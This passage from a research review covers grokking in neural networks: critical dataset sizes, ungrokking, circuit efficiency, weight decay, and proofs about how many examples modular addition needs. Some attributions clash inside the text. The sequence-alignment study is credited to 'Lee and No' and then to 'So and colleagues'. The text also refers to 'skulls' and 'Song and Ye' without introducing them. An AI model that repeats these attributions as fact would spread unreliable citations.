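Kataria also reports a sharp boundary near λ = 1. At or above this value nearly all configurations generalised, compared with fewer than 60% at λ = 0.1. Kataria conjectures that the memorising solution is stable below the boundary, so longer training would not help, but the runs don't establish this. Many networks below the boundary did generalise, and one configuration with λ = 0.1 did so in all five reruns with different seeds, after about 13,000 steps on average. The networks that failed were trained for only 150,000 steps, whereas a network with no weight decay in the original grokking experiment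 took close to a million. The boundary therefore looks more like a change in the odds of generalising within a fixed time than a point below which memorisation is stable.

Kataria also tracked the weight norm in 20 runs. Fourteen had a noticeable delay between memorising and generalising, and in all 14 the norm shrank during that delay, typically to 42% of its earlier value. The norm at the moment of memorising did not predict the length of the delay.

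Other experiments suggest that both the exponents and the boundary depend on the set-up. For one-layer transformers, *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) gives a delay proportional to 1/λ and 1/η. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that either too much or too little weight decay prevented generalisation on addition modulo 97. Even at λ = 3, the highest value in Kataria's sweep, one fast configuration failed in one of five reruns, and its timing varied by 68%, compared with about 8% for a typical configuration.

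### Critical sizes for text

*Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (Zhu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) was an earlier attempt to extend these findings to language. It proposed three regimes. With too little data, a network only memorises. Around a critical dataset size, it memorises first and generalises later. With more data than that, it does both at about the same time.

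Modular addition fitted this pattern well. A one-layer transformer trained on 1,000 or 1,500 of the 12,769 possible sums did not reach 50% accuracy on held-out sums, but with 2,000 it grokked. Near the critical size, it took about 3,500 steps to generalise. With more data this fell to about 500, close to the time needed to memorise. Kataria's smallest training set for the same task had about 3,830 sums, nearly twice the size at which this transformer grokked. This is another reason to doubt that the power law describes the threshold.

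The language results are less clear. Zhu and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer from scratch to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. After it had memorised the training reviews, its accuracy on new ones stayed near 50%, the chance level, until about step 350,000, then jumped to about 87%. When they varied the amount of data, accuracy improved gradually from about 67% to about 80%. Above the critical size, the time to generalise levelled off at around 400,000 steps instead of dropping sharply, as one would expect in the surplus regime. On a larger set of Yelp reviews, memorising and generalising did coincide when data was plentiful, but cutting the data to a tenth reduced performance by only about 5%, so it is hard to see a threshold there.

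To produce grokking on text, the researchers multiplied the starting weights by ten and used little weight decay. Large starting weights can cause a delay by themselves, as in the handwritten-digit experiment, where the delay disappeared under standard training. The networks were also small classifiers, very different from the models the title suggests. So the modular addition result is solid evidence of a critical size, while the text results show that a network whose learning is artificially delayed does better with more data. Among the IMDB classifiers, larger networks needed more data to reach a given accuracy, so the critical size depends on both the network and the task.

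### A task that slows down with more data

Lee and No (2026), in *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, found a task where more data delays generalisation, even once the network can generalise. All the results discussed above suggest that more data makes such a network generalise sooner or leaves the timing unchanged.

Biologists use the Needleman–Wunsch method to line up two DNA sequences. It fills in a table of scores, where each cell is the highest of three results calculated from the cells above, to the left, and diagonally up and to the left. In this experiment, a match adds 5 to the diagonal score, a mismatch subtracts 4 from it, and a gap subtracts 5 from the score above or to the left. If the two sequences start with the same letter, the first interior cell is the maximum of 0 + 5, −5 − 5 and −5 − 5, which is 5. The transformers received two five-letter sequences and had to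 produce all 36 numbers in the table, and a partly correct table received no credit.

So and colleagues trained networks on between 200 and 100,000 examples. The networks reached 98% held-out accuracy in the fewest updates at an intermediate dataset size. With larger datasets, training and held-out accuracy rose almost together, but both took longer to reach that level. The pattern persisted across several network depths and batch sizes. Three-digit multiplication showed no such slowdown when the network gave the answer directly, but it did when the network also wrote out the partial products.

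The slowdown is measured in updates, and each update used 160 examples. A pass through the data therefore takes about 31 updates with 5,000 examples and 625 with 100,000. Measured in passes, larger datasets still needed less training. Kataria's steps were full passes, so the two results do not directly conflict. An experimenter who ran the series of skulls would also have to choose whether to hold updates or passes constant. With a fixed number of updates, each additional skull would leave less practice on the others, and a network that failed to unify might have needed longer training.

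### The random-suffix probe

To separate rule learning from memorisation, So and colleagues added four random binary digits to the end of every answer. Each example kept the same four digits throughout training. The scores in the table follow a rule, but nothing predicts the digits, so a network can get them right only by memorising them.

On small datasets, the networks learned the tables and the suffixes at about the same pace and did badly on new sequences, as we would expect if they were memorising both. On larger datasets, they learned the tables first, even though a table is much longer than a suffix. As held-out accuracy began to rise, training accuracy on the tables roughly equalled held-out accuracy plus accuracy on the suffixes. This suggests that the networks got some training examples right by using a partly learned rule and others by memory, and that the rule had started to form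 before memorisation was complete.

Partial rule learning also explains why adding data sometimes made the training set faster to fit. A rule that covers many examples leaves fewer to memorise one by one. But memorising the suffixes took longer as the dataset grew. If the model also has to fit some of the scores in the table one by one before it learns the complete rule, the extra time this takes on larger datasets could contribute to the slowdown. The probe doesn't measure this directly, since the scores and the suffixes are different targets.

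### Accidental clues in small samples

So and colleagues then looked for what makes some rules quicker to learn than others. They used cellular automata, in which a row of cells, each 0 or 1, changes step by step. A cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. The networks saw a row of 20 cells and had to predict the next eight rows. Changing the rule left the length and format of the answer the same, but the networks responded very differently to more data:

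| Rule | Next value of a cell | Effect of more data |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 110 | 1 for five of the eight possible neighbourhoods | Faster at first, then level |
| Rule 90 | 1 if the left and right neighbours differ | Shorter delay at first, then slower learning |
| Rule 150 | 1 if an odd number of the three cells are 1 | Little generalisation at any size |

In Rule 110, always guessing 1 is right more often than not, and looking at a single cell helps further, so a network can improve gradually. In Rule 90, if the starting cells are random, knowing one neighbour doesn't help, because the new cell is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. The network has to combine both neighbours to improve at all.

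In a small random sample, however, the new cell might by chance match its left neighbour slightly more than half the time, which would give the network a weak clue to start from. As the sample grows, this imbalance tends to shrink and the clue fades.

So and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways. First, they trained networks on rows with 13 to 15 ones out of 20. In these rows, if a cell's left neighbour is 1, the cell's next value is 1 only about 30% of the time, so a single neighbour is a useful clue. With larger datasets, these networks needed far fewer updates to reach 98% accuracy on unbiased rows.

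Second, they built two training sets of 2,000 rows that had the same answers in the same proportions. One kept its accidental single-neighbour clues at the first step, and the other had none. On average, networks trained on the set without the clues took longer to fit it. This test is weaker than the first because it measured fitting rather than generalisation, and because removing the clues also changed other features of the rows. The researchers have not measured comparable clues in the sequence-alignment task.

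The clues can also be only part of the explanation. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Faster Training*, studied a task in which the answer depends on whether the number of −1s among six particular digits, out of 20, is even or odd. Training on 16,384 examples took 1,500 steps, while training on all 1,048,576 possible inputs took more than 2,000, even though every step used the whole dataset. The advantage remained when they removed the imbalances in the inputs and the links between single digits and answers.

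One proposed explanation for the advantage of small datasets is that chance patterns in a small sample make the last layer's weights grow, which speeds up learning in the first layer. Training on a small dataset with random answers gave a comparable boost, so the boost cannot depend on information about the rule. Adjusting the starting weights or learning rates of individual layers removed much of the gap. If this explanation is right, the advantage is in training speed and doesn't suggest that fewer examples lead to a better-organised solution.

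### Repeating fewer examples

Charton and Kempe (2024) had already found in *Emergent properties with repeated examples* that repetition can determine whether a network learns a task. One of their tasks was to multiply two numbers between 1 and a million, modulo 67. Every transformer trained on 600 million examples in total, counting repeats. Some trained on a small set of examples many times, while others trained on nearly every example only once.

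| Distinct examples | Average repetitions | Networks reaching 99% accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 600 | 0 of 5 | 1.6% |
| 5 million | 120 | 0 of 5 | 3.8% |
| 10 million | 60 | 0 of 5 | 4.4% |
| 25 million | 24 | 6 of 25 | 40.4% |
| 50 million | 12 | 7 of 25 | 59.5% |
| 100 million | 6 | 0 of 30 | 5.4% |
| Unlimited | About 1 | 0 of 30 | 3.0% |

The smallest training sets led to overfitting, which fits the idea of a critical size. But the largest ones also failed within this budget. When Charton and Kempe extended training to 2 billion examples, 5 of 19 networks with 100 million distinct examples learned the task, but none with unlimited fresh examples did. The networks with 100 million had therefore failed earlier at least partly because they hadn't trained long enough.

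Even 50 million examples are only 0.005% of the trillion possible pairs, while the permutation experiments needed about a quarter of their table. The critical data fraction for one task is therefore a poor guide to the critical fraction for another. The networks trained on the trillion-pair task received their numbers as digits in base 1,000 rather than as unrelated symbols, and they had millions of examples.

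Mixing the two approaches worked better still. On another task, finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, Charton and Kempe trained networks on 100 million examples, repeating a random 50,000 of them about 3,000 times each and the rest four or five times. These networks learned to recognise 69 of the divisors from 1 to 100, compared with 27 for networks that saw all the examples equally often. Choosing the repeated examples carefully brought little or no further benefit, so the gain seems to come from repetition itself.

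Charton and Kempe distinguish their result from grokking because they saw no long delay after memorisation and the effect did not depend on a particular optimiser. The result is still a problem for the simple claim that more examples bring a network closer to a general rule. With a fixed amount of training, new examples replace repeated ones, and on these tasks the networks needed both.

Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, report a similar effect in a language model with 7 billion weights. They trained it further on worked solutions to problems, then tested it on competition mathematics and graduate-level science. Thirty-two passes through 1,600 solutions gave an average accuracy of 39%, against 17% for one pass through 51,200. Much of the difference may arise because the model finished only 24% of its answers within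 the length limit after a single pass, compared with about 89% after 32 passes, and unfinished answers count as wrong. Training on solutions with wrong final answers also worked about as well as training on correct ones, so the model was probably not learning a new mathematical rule from them.

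## Why there is a critical dataset size

A network trained on too few sums never learns to add. One explanation is that a small training set doesn't determine the rule, because many arrangements of the numbers fit the data equally well. Another is that storing a few answers requires a smaller weight norm than computing them, so weight decay favours the memorising circuit even when the data does determine the rule. Both explanations predict a critical dataset size, but they make different predictions about a network that has already learned the rule and then continues training with most of its examples removed.

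### Enough examples to fix the arrangement

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) developed the first explanation in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, using a deliberately simple network. It stores an embedding for each number, adds the embeddings of the two numbers in the problem, and passes the sum to a decoder, a small network that turns it into an answer. The task is ordinary addition, without wrapping around, and a + b counts as the same example as b + a.

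Write Eₙ for the embedding of n, and suppose the training set contains both 0 + 2 and 1 + 1. The decoder has to give the answer 2 for both. If it never gives the same output for two different totals, the totals must be equal:

E₀ + E₂ = E₁ + E₁

This puts the embedding of 1 exactly midway between those of 0 and 2. In general, if two training sums have the same answer, i + j = m + n, then Eᵢ + Eⱼ = Eₘ + Eₙ, so the four embeddings are the corners of a parallelogram, which can be flattened into a line, as it is here.

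The numbers 0 to 3 are enough to show how this produces a threshold. The training set below contains the nine sums in bold, and only 1 + 2 is held out:

| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | **0** | **1** | **2** | **3** |
| **1** | | **2** | 3 | **4** |
| **2** | | | **4** | **5** |
| **3** | | | | **6** |

The sums 0 + 2 and 1 + 1 put 1 midway between 0 and 2, and the sums 1 + 3 and 2 + 2 put 2 midway between 1 and 3. The four numbers are therefore evenly spaced on a line, so E₁ + E₂ equals E₀ + E₃. Since the network has learned that 0 + 3 is 3, it also outputs 3 for 1 + 2.

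Without 2 + 2 in the training set, nothing ties the position of 3 to the other numbers. The network can fit every remaining example with E₃ almost anywhere, so it will get 1 + 2 right only by luck.

Shifting or stretching the whole line breaks none of these equations. For p numbers, the training set must supply p − 2 independent equations to determine everything else about the arrangement. Liu and colleagues give an example with the numbers 0 to 5 in which seven of the 21 possible sums are enough to fix the line. (They count eight, but 2 + 4 appears twice in their list.) On this account, the critical dataset size is the smallest amount of data that determines the arrangement.

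To predict where the threshold falls for random training sets, they used an effective theory, a simplified model of the kind physicists use when the full system is too complicated. It leaves out the decoder and assumes that the embeddings move downhill on a single quantity:

ℓ = (average of |Eᵢ + Eⱼ − Eₘ − Eₙ|²) / Σ|Eₖ|²

The average is over all pairs of training sums with the same answer. Dividing by the total size of the embeddings keeps ℓ from falling just because the embeddings shrink towards zero.

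In this model, each way of departing from an even line fades exponentially at its own rate, and the slowest rate determines how long the network takes to generalise. If the training set is too small, the slowest rate is zero and that departure never fades. Just above the minimum size, the rate is small and generalisation is slow, which could explain why Kataria's power law does not capture the steep rise in training time there.

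For sums of the numbers 0 to 9, the predicted threshold was about 40% of the data, or 22 of the 55 sums. In trained networks, the time taken to form 95% of the possible parallelograms rose abruptly at about the same fraction. For the table of permutations of three objects, which has 36 entries, the threshold in trained networks was about half the entries.

This threshold concerns the representation itself, so the theory is unusually relevant to holistic unification. Below the threshold, the numbers can sit in several unrelated groups, while above it one arrangement can serve every sum. But the researchers built a single addition step into the network, so it could not have learned two separate ones. Sufficient data also didn't guarantee an orderly result. Of the networks trained on the numbers 0 to 3 with enough sums to determine the line, some formed all of it and others only part, depending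 on the learning rates and the random starting weights.

### Four outcomes from the same amount of data

Liu and colleagues also held the data at 45 of the 55 sums, about twice the threshold, and varied the learning rates and the decoder's weight decay. They sorted the runs into four phases, according to whether accuracy passed 90% within 100,000 steps:

| Phase | Training accuracy above 90% | Held-out accuracy above 90% |
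|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Yes | Yes, less than 1,000 steps later |
| Grokking | Yes | Yes, but at least 1,000 steps later |
| Memorisation | Yes | No |
| Confusion | No | No |

When the decoder learned quickly and the embeddings slowly, the network memorised, because the decoder fitted the training sums before the embeddings could line up. When the embeddings learned somewhat faster than the decoder, the network reached comprehension. Grokking occurred in the region between comprehension and memorisation, and the researchers regard it as a symptom of badly chosen settings. So a network can have twice the data needed to determine the rule and still only memorise the training sums.

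### When storing answers costs more than computing them

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) developed the second explanation in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. They call one circuit more efficient than another if it can give the right answer a higher score with the same weight norm. Once a network gets every training example right, it can still lower its loss by raising those scores. That takes larger weights, but weight decay keeps shrinking them, so training favours the more efficient circuit.

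They argue that three conditions together are enough for grokking:

1. Both circuits fit the training examples, but only the general one works on held-out examples.
2. The general circuit is more efficient.
3. The network learns the general circuit more slowly.

They checked this in a simulation with two ready-made tables of answers, a general table that was right everywhere and another that was right only on the training examples. Training adjusted only how strongly each table contributed. With all three conditions in place, the simulation grokked. When the general table was less efficient, held-out loss never fell. When both tables' contributions could grow equally fast, held-out loss fell along with training loss. The simulation shows that the conditions can produce grokking, but it can't show that real networks meet them, because real networks have to build their circuits.

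Dataset size affects the second condition. A circuit that adds correctly can already handle the next sum, whereas a lookup table needs another entry. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the effect. Suppose that, for scores of a given strength, the general circuit needs squared weights totalling 120, and the memorising circuit needs 0.1 for every example it stores:

| Training examples | Cost of memorising | Cost of the general circuit | Cheaper circuit |
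|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 40 | 120 | Memorising |
| 1,200 | 120 | 120 | Neither |
| 4,000 | 400 | 120 | General |

With these numbers, the critical dataset size is 1,200.

Varma and colleagues measured the weight norm needed for memorising and for the general circuit separately, using one-layer transformers and addition modulo 113. To isolate memorising, they trained networks on random answers. To isolate the general circuit, they used large training sets and checked that more than 95% of the size of the scores came from the waves used in adding by rotation. For scores of a given size, the memorising networks needed a larger weight norm as the number of examples grew, but the general networks did not. The results varied a good deal with the random starting weights, and the researchers suspect this is because some choices of frequencies are more efficient than others.

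This account gives less reason to expect more data to unify a network that has one good adder for bricks and another for apples. Neither adder has to change when another brick sum arrives, so extra examples don't increase the parameter norm needed to keep both. Weight decay might still push the network towards a single adder, but it would do so at any dataset size. The norm would rise if the data contained more *kinds* of object and each kind had its own adder. The proposed series of skulls works this way, because each new skull adds another half to encode. Circuit efficiency therefore gives a reason to expect a data threshold for unification only where new data adds to the number of fragments.

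Regional heuristics are harder to classify as either memorising or general circuits. They should become less efficient when new examples fall into the gaps between them, and stay equally efficient otherwise. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation relies on there being no circuits between the memorising and general kinds. They expect realistic networks to contain many circuits with a wide range of efficiencies.

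### Losing the rule again

If the general circuit survives only because it is more efficient, taking away examples should eventually make the network stop using it. Varma and colleagues predicted this effect and named it ungrokking. They trained networks on all 12,769 sums until the networks answered every one correctly, then continued training on random subsets. One set of runs used seven subset sizes between 390 and 1,494, with ten random seeds for each.

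With the smallest subsets, accuracy on the other sums fell from 100% to nearly zero, while accuracy on the subset stayed at 100%. The change was sharp, with intermediate accuracy only in a narrow range of subset sizes. The experiments covered nine more tasks, including other modular operations and permutations, and accuracy also fell in many of them, often to nearly zero.

Ungrokking resembles catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one. But these networks had nothing new to learn, because the smaller training set was the original with some sums removed, and they already answered the remaining sums correctly.

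The researchers also looked for the change inside the network by splitting the right answer's score into a part from the rotation algorithm and a remainder, which they attributed to memorisation. The rotation algorithm's part was smaller relative to the remainder when the network was trained on smaller subsets, and the ratio varied by a factor of about a million across subset sizes. The split tends to attribute some of memorisation's contribution to the rotation algorithm, which would make the decline look smaller than it was.

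A shared mechanism may therefore not be permanent. If a network merges its separate ways of adding because the data makes merging more efficient, it could lose the merged version when the data shrinks. A model that had unified a topic during broad training might fragment it again during long training on a narrow set of examples. The experiment doesn't show this directly, since it turned a rule into stored answers rather than splitting one adder into two. It also used long training with weight decay, so it gives little reason to expect the same from a brief update.

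Networks can also lose a rule without any reduction in the data. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes networks that lost their ability to generalise on the original dataset after training for on the order of 10 million steps without weight decay. Circuit efficiency does not predict this, because that account relies on weight decay to favour efficient circuits.

### Settling halfway

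Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient. Varma and colleagues reasoned that a network might then end up with either circuit or a mixture of both. A mixture would produce semi-grokking, a late rise to middling accuracy.

Semi-grokking was hard to produce because the critical dataset size varies with the random starting weights and training near it is extremely slow. The experiment used 200 networks, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050. At least six showed clear semi-grokking at the end of training, including one with 83% accuracy on held-out sums.

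Semi-grokking supports the theory less strongly than ungrokking does, because the theory implied only that it was possible, and it appeared in only six of 200 runs. It may also be temporary. One network with 1,532 examples rose to about 55% test accuracy after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million, and then reached 100% as its weight norm suddenly dropped. The researchers guess that many of the semi-grokked runs would also have generalised fully if training had continued.

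They speculate that in runs with several plateaus, the network first finds one general circuit and later a more efficient one. If so, one general mechanism would be replacing another, which is much closer to holistic unification than a general mechanism replacing a lookup table. Nobody has yet examined the circuits in one of these networks at successive plateaus to check.

Part of the apparent minimum dataset size may reflect when researchers stop training. The network that generalised with 1,532 examples took 18 million epochs to do so, and Zhu and colleagues' transformer failed at close to that dataset size.

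### One threshold or two

The critical size differed depending on whether a network had already learned the rule, whereas a single critical size would be the same in both cases. A network that started from random weights reached about 70% accuracy with around 2,000 examples. Networks that had already learned the rule from the full table fell to about 70% only when the data was cut to between 800 and 1,000 examples. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical size is "an oversimplified concept", because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

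The gap suggests that it takes more data to learn a rule than to keep it. If the same is true of unified representations, two networks now training on the same data could differ because one was trained on more data earlier.

These results also help to distinguish the two explanations. In the effective theory, the right arrangement gives ℓ = 0 on any subset of the sums, so removing examples makes other arrangements possible but doesn't push the network away from the right one. Circuit efficiency explains what does push it away during ungrokking.

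A rough count supports the same conclusion. On a single circle, addition modulo 113 has 113 input positions and 113 answer positions, and each training sum gives one equation relating them. About 225 well-chosen sums would fix all the positions. A random sample would need around 600, mostly so that every answer appears at least once. With 800 to 1,000 sums, the data should still determine the rule for any learner that searches for such an arrangement, yet the networks lost much of their accuracy.

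Varma and colleagues also object that the theory of Liu and colleagues cannot explain semi-grokking. This is less convincing because a partly determined arrangement would get some held-out sums right and others wrong. The two explanations are compatible if determining the rule requires a minimum amount of data and the weight norm needed for memorising sets a higher threshold in practice. That minimum is a large share of a table of 55 sums but a small share of a table of 12,769.

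A third explanation comes from percolation, the study of when a network of links becomes connected. *The Semantic Landscape Paradigm for Neural Networks* (Gokhale, 2023) models training as movement between possible algorithms, with more data adding more links between them. Below a critical dataset size D_c, no path leads from memorising to the general rule. Above it, the time to generalise varies as 1/(D − D_c), where D is the dataset size, so it also grows without limit near the threshold. This model does not easily explain ungrokking, because removing links should leave a neural network stuck at the general rule instead of returning it to memorising.

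### Proofs about the number of examples

Mathematicians have since proved results about how many examples modular addition requires. *Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) first analyzes the early stage of training, when a network mostly recombines features that come from its random starting weights. Theorists call this the kernel regime. The network receives the numbers as unrelated symbols, so at this stage the true addition table is exactly as hard to learn as any version with the symbols shuffled. The network's fixed features would have to work for all the shuffled tables at once.

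They proved that such a learner cannot achieve a low squared error without seeing at least a fixed share of all p² pairs, however large p is. They also proved that a wide enough network can fit its training examples at this stage, which explains why memorising comes first. (A high squared error doesn't strictly imply many wrong answers, and a matching proof for accuracy remains open.)

A network needs far less data once it starts to change its features. The same researchers proved that about p^(5/3) examples are enough if the network fits them by a wide margin relative to its largest weight. In their experiments, the features changed little until the network had fitted its training data, then changed a great deal.

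Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, revised the idea of a threshold by following individual neurons in a two-layer network. After the output layer has fitted the training data, each neuron in the hidden layer climbs its own "energy" landscape:

E(w) = ½‖Yᵀσ(Xw)‖²

Here w is the neuron's weights, X holds the training inputs, Y holds the right answers (adjusted to average zero), and σ is the neuron's nonlinear function. The energy is high when the neuron's activations correlate strongly with the answers. With the full table of sums, every peak of the energy is a wave of a single frequency, the same kind of wave that Nanda and colleagues found in trained networks. Tian proved that these peaks remain with about p log p random examples. With too few examples, the peaks can become memorising solutions.

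Networks whose neurons compute sine waves have the lowest data requirement. Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, showed that two such neurons can add modulo p exactly. If the number of neurons stays fixed as p grows, any network of this type that fits about p examples, up to logarithmic factors, will generalise. They also proved that a broad class of learners needs at least on the order of p examples.

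| Result | Condition | Examples | Required share of all pairs when p doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohamadi and colleagues, early training | Features stay near their random start | At least a fixed share of p² | Stays the same |
| Mohamadi and colleagues, later training | Wide margin relative to the largest weight | About p^(5/3) is enough | Falls by about a fifth |
| Tian | Single-frequency peaks survive | About p log p is enough | Falls by somewhat under half |
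| Huang and Li | Fixed number of sine neurons | About p, both enough and necessary | Falls by about half |

These formulas show why there is no universal critical fraction. If a network can change its features, the share of the table it needs to generalise shrinks as the table grows. Tian confirmed this in trained networks, where the boundary between memorising and generalising followed the predicted curve across many moduli. The formulas leave out constant factors, so they don't predict the threshold for any particular modulus.

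The proofs also suggest why permutations need more data than modular addition. Tian's data requirement grows with d², where d is the size of the matrices that represent the operation. For modular addition d is 1, but distinguishing all the permutations of five objects takes matrices of at least 4 × 4. Liu and colleagues found a related obstacle. A network needs two known parallelograms to derive a new one when the order of the inputs doesn't matter, and three when it does.

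Near the boundary, Tian's landscape can contain both general and memorising peaks, and the learning rate can determine which kind a network reaches. When trained on 3,225 of the 16,129 sums modulo 127, networks with learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 found the waves, while one with a rate of 0.005 found a memorising solution. The memorising peaks were higher in this case, but smaller steps kept the networks on the slopes of the general ones.

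The choice of examples also matters. Tian proved that if every training sum has the same answer, memorising solutions are the only peaks in the landscape. Adding more sums with that answer would not help, so the number of examples alone doesn't determine whether a network finds the rule.

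## What weight decay does and whether it is needed

Weight decay favours the general circuit when that circuit needs smaller weights than stored answers do. But the network in the original grokking experiment, which learned division modulo 97, trained without weight decay and still generalised. Weight decay can therefore move a network from stored answers to a rule, but other things must be able to do so too.

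### Why a fitted network keeps changing

Once a network fits its training examples, the gradient is close to zero, but weight decay keeps shrinking the weights at the same rate. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, every weight loses 0.1% of its size per step. Without an opposing gradient, the weights would halve in about 700 steps, or in about 7,000 with a weight decay of 0.1.

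The gradient counteracts weight decay, but not equally on every weight. Take a network that multiplies its input by two weights, u and v. Its one training example has the input 1 and the answer 1, so any pair with uv = 1 fits perfectly. Suppose training has reached u = 4 and v = 0.25. If weight decay takes 1% off each, they become 3.96 and 0.2475, and the output drops to 0.98. The gradient now raises both weights to correct the error, but it raises v 16 times as much as u, because u is 16 times as large as v and so a change in v affects the output 16 times as much as the same change in u. Over many steps, u falls and v rises until both are close to 1. The sum of their squares drops from about 16 to about 2, while the output stays close to 1.

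All the pairs in this example compute the same function, but in a larger network, many settings of the weights agree on the training examples and disagree on held-out ones. Weight decay moves the network among these settings towards a smaller norm. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes a fast phase, in which the network reaches a solution that fits the training data, and a slow phase, in which it drifts through other solutions that also fit. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, solved the slow phase exactly for linear models. Only weight decay moves the weights along directions that leave the training predictions unchanged, so the grokking delay is inversely proportional to the learning rate times the weight decay. Kim found the same relationship in networks trained on modular addition.

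### An L and a U

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) measured how generalisation depends on the weight norm. They held the norm fixed by rescaling the weights after every step, trained until the loss settled, and recorded the training and held-out loss. They repeated this at many norms. Training loss is high at very small norms, then drops to nearly zero and stays there as the norm increases, forming an L-shaped curve. Held-out loss forms a U-shaped curve, high at both small and large norms and lowest in between.

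A network that starts with too large a norm quickly finds weights that fit the training examples, because the L is flat there. Weight decay then slowly shrinks the norm towards the bottom of the U. If w₀ is the starting norm, w_c is the norm at the bottom and γ is the fraction by which the weights shrink per step, the delay is roughly:

t ≈ ln(w₀ / w_c) / γ

Halving the weight decay should therefore double the delay. To check this, the researchers trained a small network to imitate another one from 100 examples. With starting weights twice the usual size, it failed to generalise without weight decay, generalised late with a little, and sooner with more. The time to fit the training examples hardly changed. With starting weights half the usual size, it generalised quickly at every setting, even without weight decay.

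They then used large starting weights and small training sets to produce grokking on other kinds of data:

| Task | Training examples | Starting weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | 1,000 of 60,000 images | Up to 9 times the usual size | Accuracy on new images rose long after the network fitted the training set |
| Judging film reviews | 1,000 | 6 times | Fitted within 100 steps, began to generalise around step 1,000 |
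| Predicting a property of molecules | 200 | 3 times | Held-out loss dropped sharply around step 10,000 |

The delay did not appear with the usual starting weights. The jump was much less sharp on film reviews than on arithmetic. The network for molecules had no weight decay, so something else in the training method must have moved it.

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark almost eliminated grokking on addition modulo 113 by starting a transformer at 0.8 times its usual weight norm and holding the norm constant. Training and held-out accuracy then rose nearly together.

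Networks grok arithmetic even with ordinary starting weights, and the proposed explanation is that orderly embeddings let them fit the data with smaller weights. If the embeddings are arranged randomly, the rest of the network has to sort roughly p² separate pairs, but if the numbers are in order, it has only about p totals to sort. As weight decay shrinks the weights, the network eventually can no longer fit the training examples with disorderly embeddings. The training loss then starts to rise, and its gradient pushes the embeddings into order. Learning a better representation helps less on handwritten digits, because the raw pixels already support fairly accurate answers.

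This is the most direct account of how weight decay could improve a representation rather than just remove stored answers, but it comes from the same kind of network as the effective theory, a network with a single addition step built in.

### What weight decay changes within a time limit

On the permutation table, networks trained with weight decay needed less than half as much data to generalize as networks trained with most of the other changes Power and colleagues tried. Those changes included different learning rates and batch sizes, random noise added to the weights or updates, and dropout, which switches off random activations during training. Each network was trained for 100,000 steps.

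Weight decay also worked when it pulled the weights towards their random starting values instead of towards zero, though not quite as well. Power and colleagues infer that weight decay helps partly, but not only, because small weights suit these tasks.

The result seems to conflict with Varma and colleagues' prediction that the critical dataset size should not depend on the strength of weight decay. Doubling the weight decay doubles the penalty on both the memorising and the general circuit, so the circuit with the smaller penalty still has the smaller penalty. They tested this by repeating their ungrokking experiment with several strengths of weight decay, and the curves of final accuracy against subset size overlapped almost perfectly.

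The difference comes mainly from when the experimenters stopped training. Suppose a network trained on a third of the table needs 50,000 steps to generalise at a weight decay of 1. At 0.1 it might need 500,000, and a run stopped at 100,000 would count as a failure. With more data, the network would generalise within those 100,000 steps. Stronger weight decay can therefore reduce the data needed to generalise within a fixed number of steps without changing the eventual result of training.

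The experiments also compared different things. Power and colleagues compared networks trained with and without weight decay, but circuit efficiency makes no prediction for networks trained without it. The networks of Varma and colleagues had already learned the rule, so the overlapping curves show how much data it takes to keep a rule rather than to learn one.

*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) shows how wide the useful range can be. It reports ten runs at each of eight strengths, on addition modulo 97 with a learning rate of 0.001:

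| Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Average steps to generalise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 10 | |
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 |
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 |
| 2 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 |
| 5 | 0 of 10 | |

Extending the trend down to a weight decay of 0.01 gives a delay of roughly 80,000 to 130,000 steps, so the runs with weak decay may have been too short. More time would probably not have helped the runs with a weight decay of 5, because those networks apparently never fitted their training examples.

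### Freeborn's conditionality thesis

Freeborn (2026), in *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, gives a general reason to think that unification requires some added pressure. He argues that patchwork solutions are available, because a large network can fit its data piece by piece. They are easy to find, because small steps can improve one region at a time, whereas a shared rule requires the network to pick out what many regions have in common. They are also stable, because once every training example is right, the training objective does little to favour reorganisation.

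Freeborn's conditionality thesis is that unification generally requires sustained pressure towards simplicity and a subject with a simple rule that the network can represent. He suggests that the form of the inputs may matter too, since giving each number its own symbol keeps the structure of modular addition intact.

The number of examples is not one of his conditions. On this account, more data would help only by making the patchwork harder to maintain or the rule easier to find. The thesis is therefore compatible with holistic unification but gives no reason to expect data alone to produce it.

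Freeborn also makes the stronger claim that, in modular arithmetic, a network without weight decay "remains indefinitely in the memorization regime". He cites Power and colleagues, but their division run contradicts the claim.

The mistake matters because it concerns stability, which is meant to explain why patchwork lasts. Cross-entropy is the usual loss for these tasks, and a network that has fitted its training examples can still lower it by raising the scores of the right answers. The gradient therefore never quite vanishes, and the network can keep changing. Patchwork also doesn't always come first, as Song and Ye's networks often skipped the memorised phase when they had enough data.

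A weaker version of the thesis is still tenable if the pressure towards simplicity can come from the training method itself. But if any tendency of the training method counts as pressure, a defender can always say afterwards that a network that unified must have been under pressure. To make the thesis testable, its defenders have to specify the source of pressure in advance, so that an experimenter can remove it.

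### Generalising without a penalty on the weights

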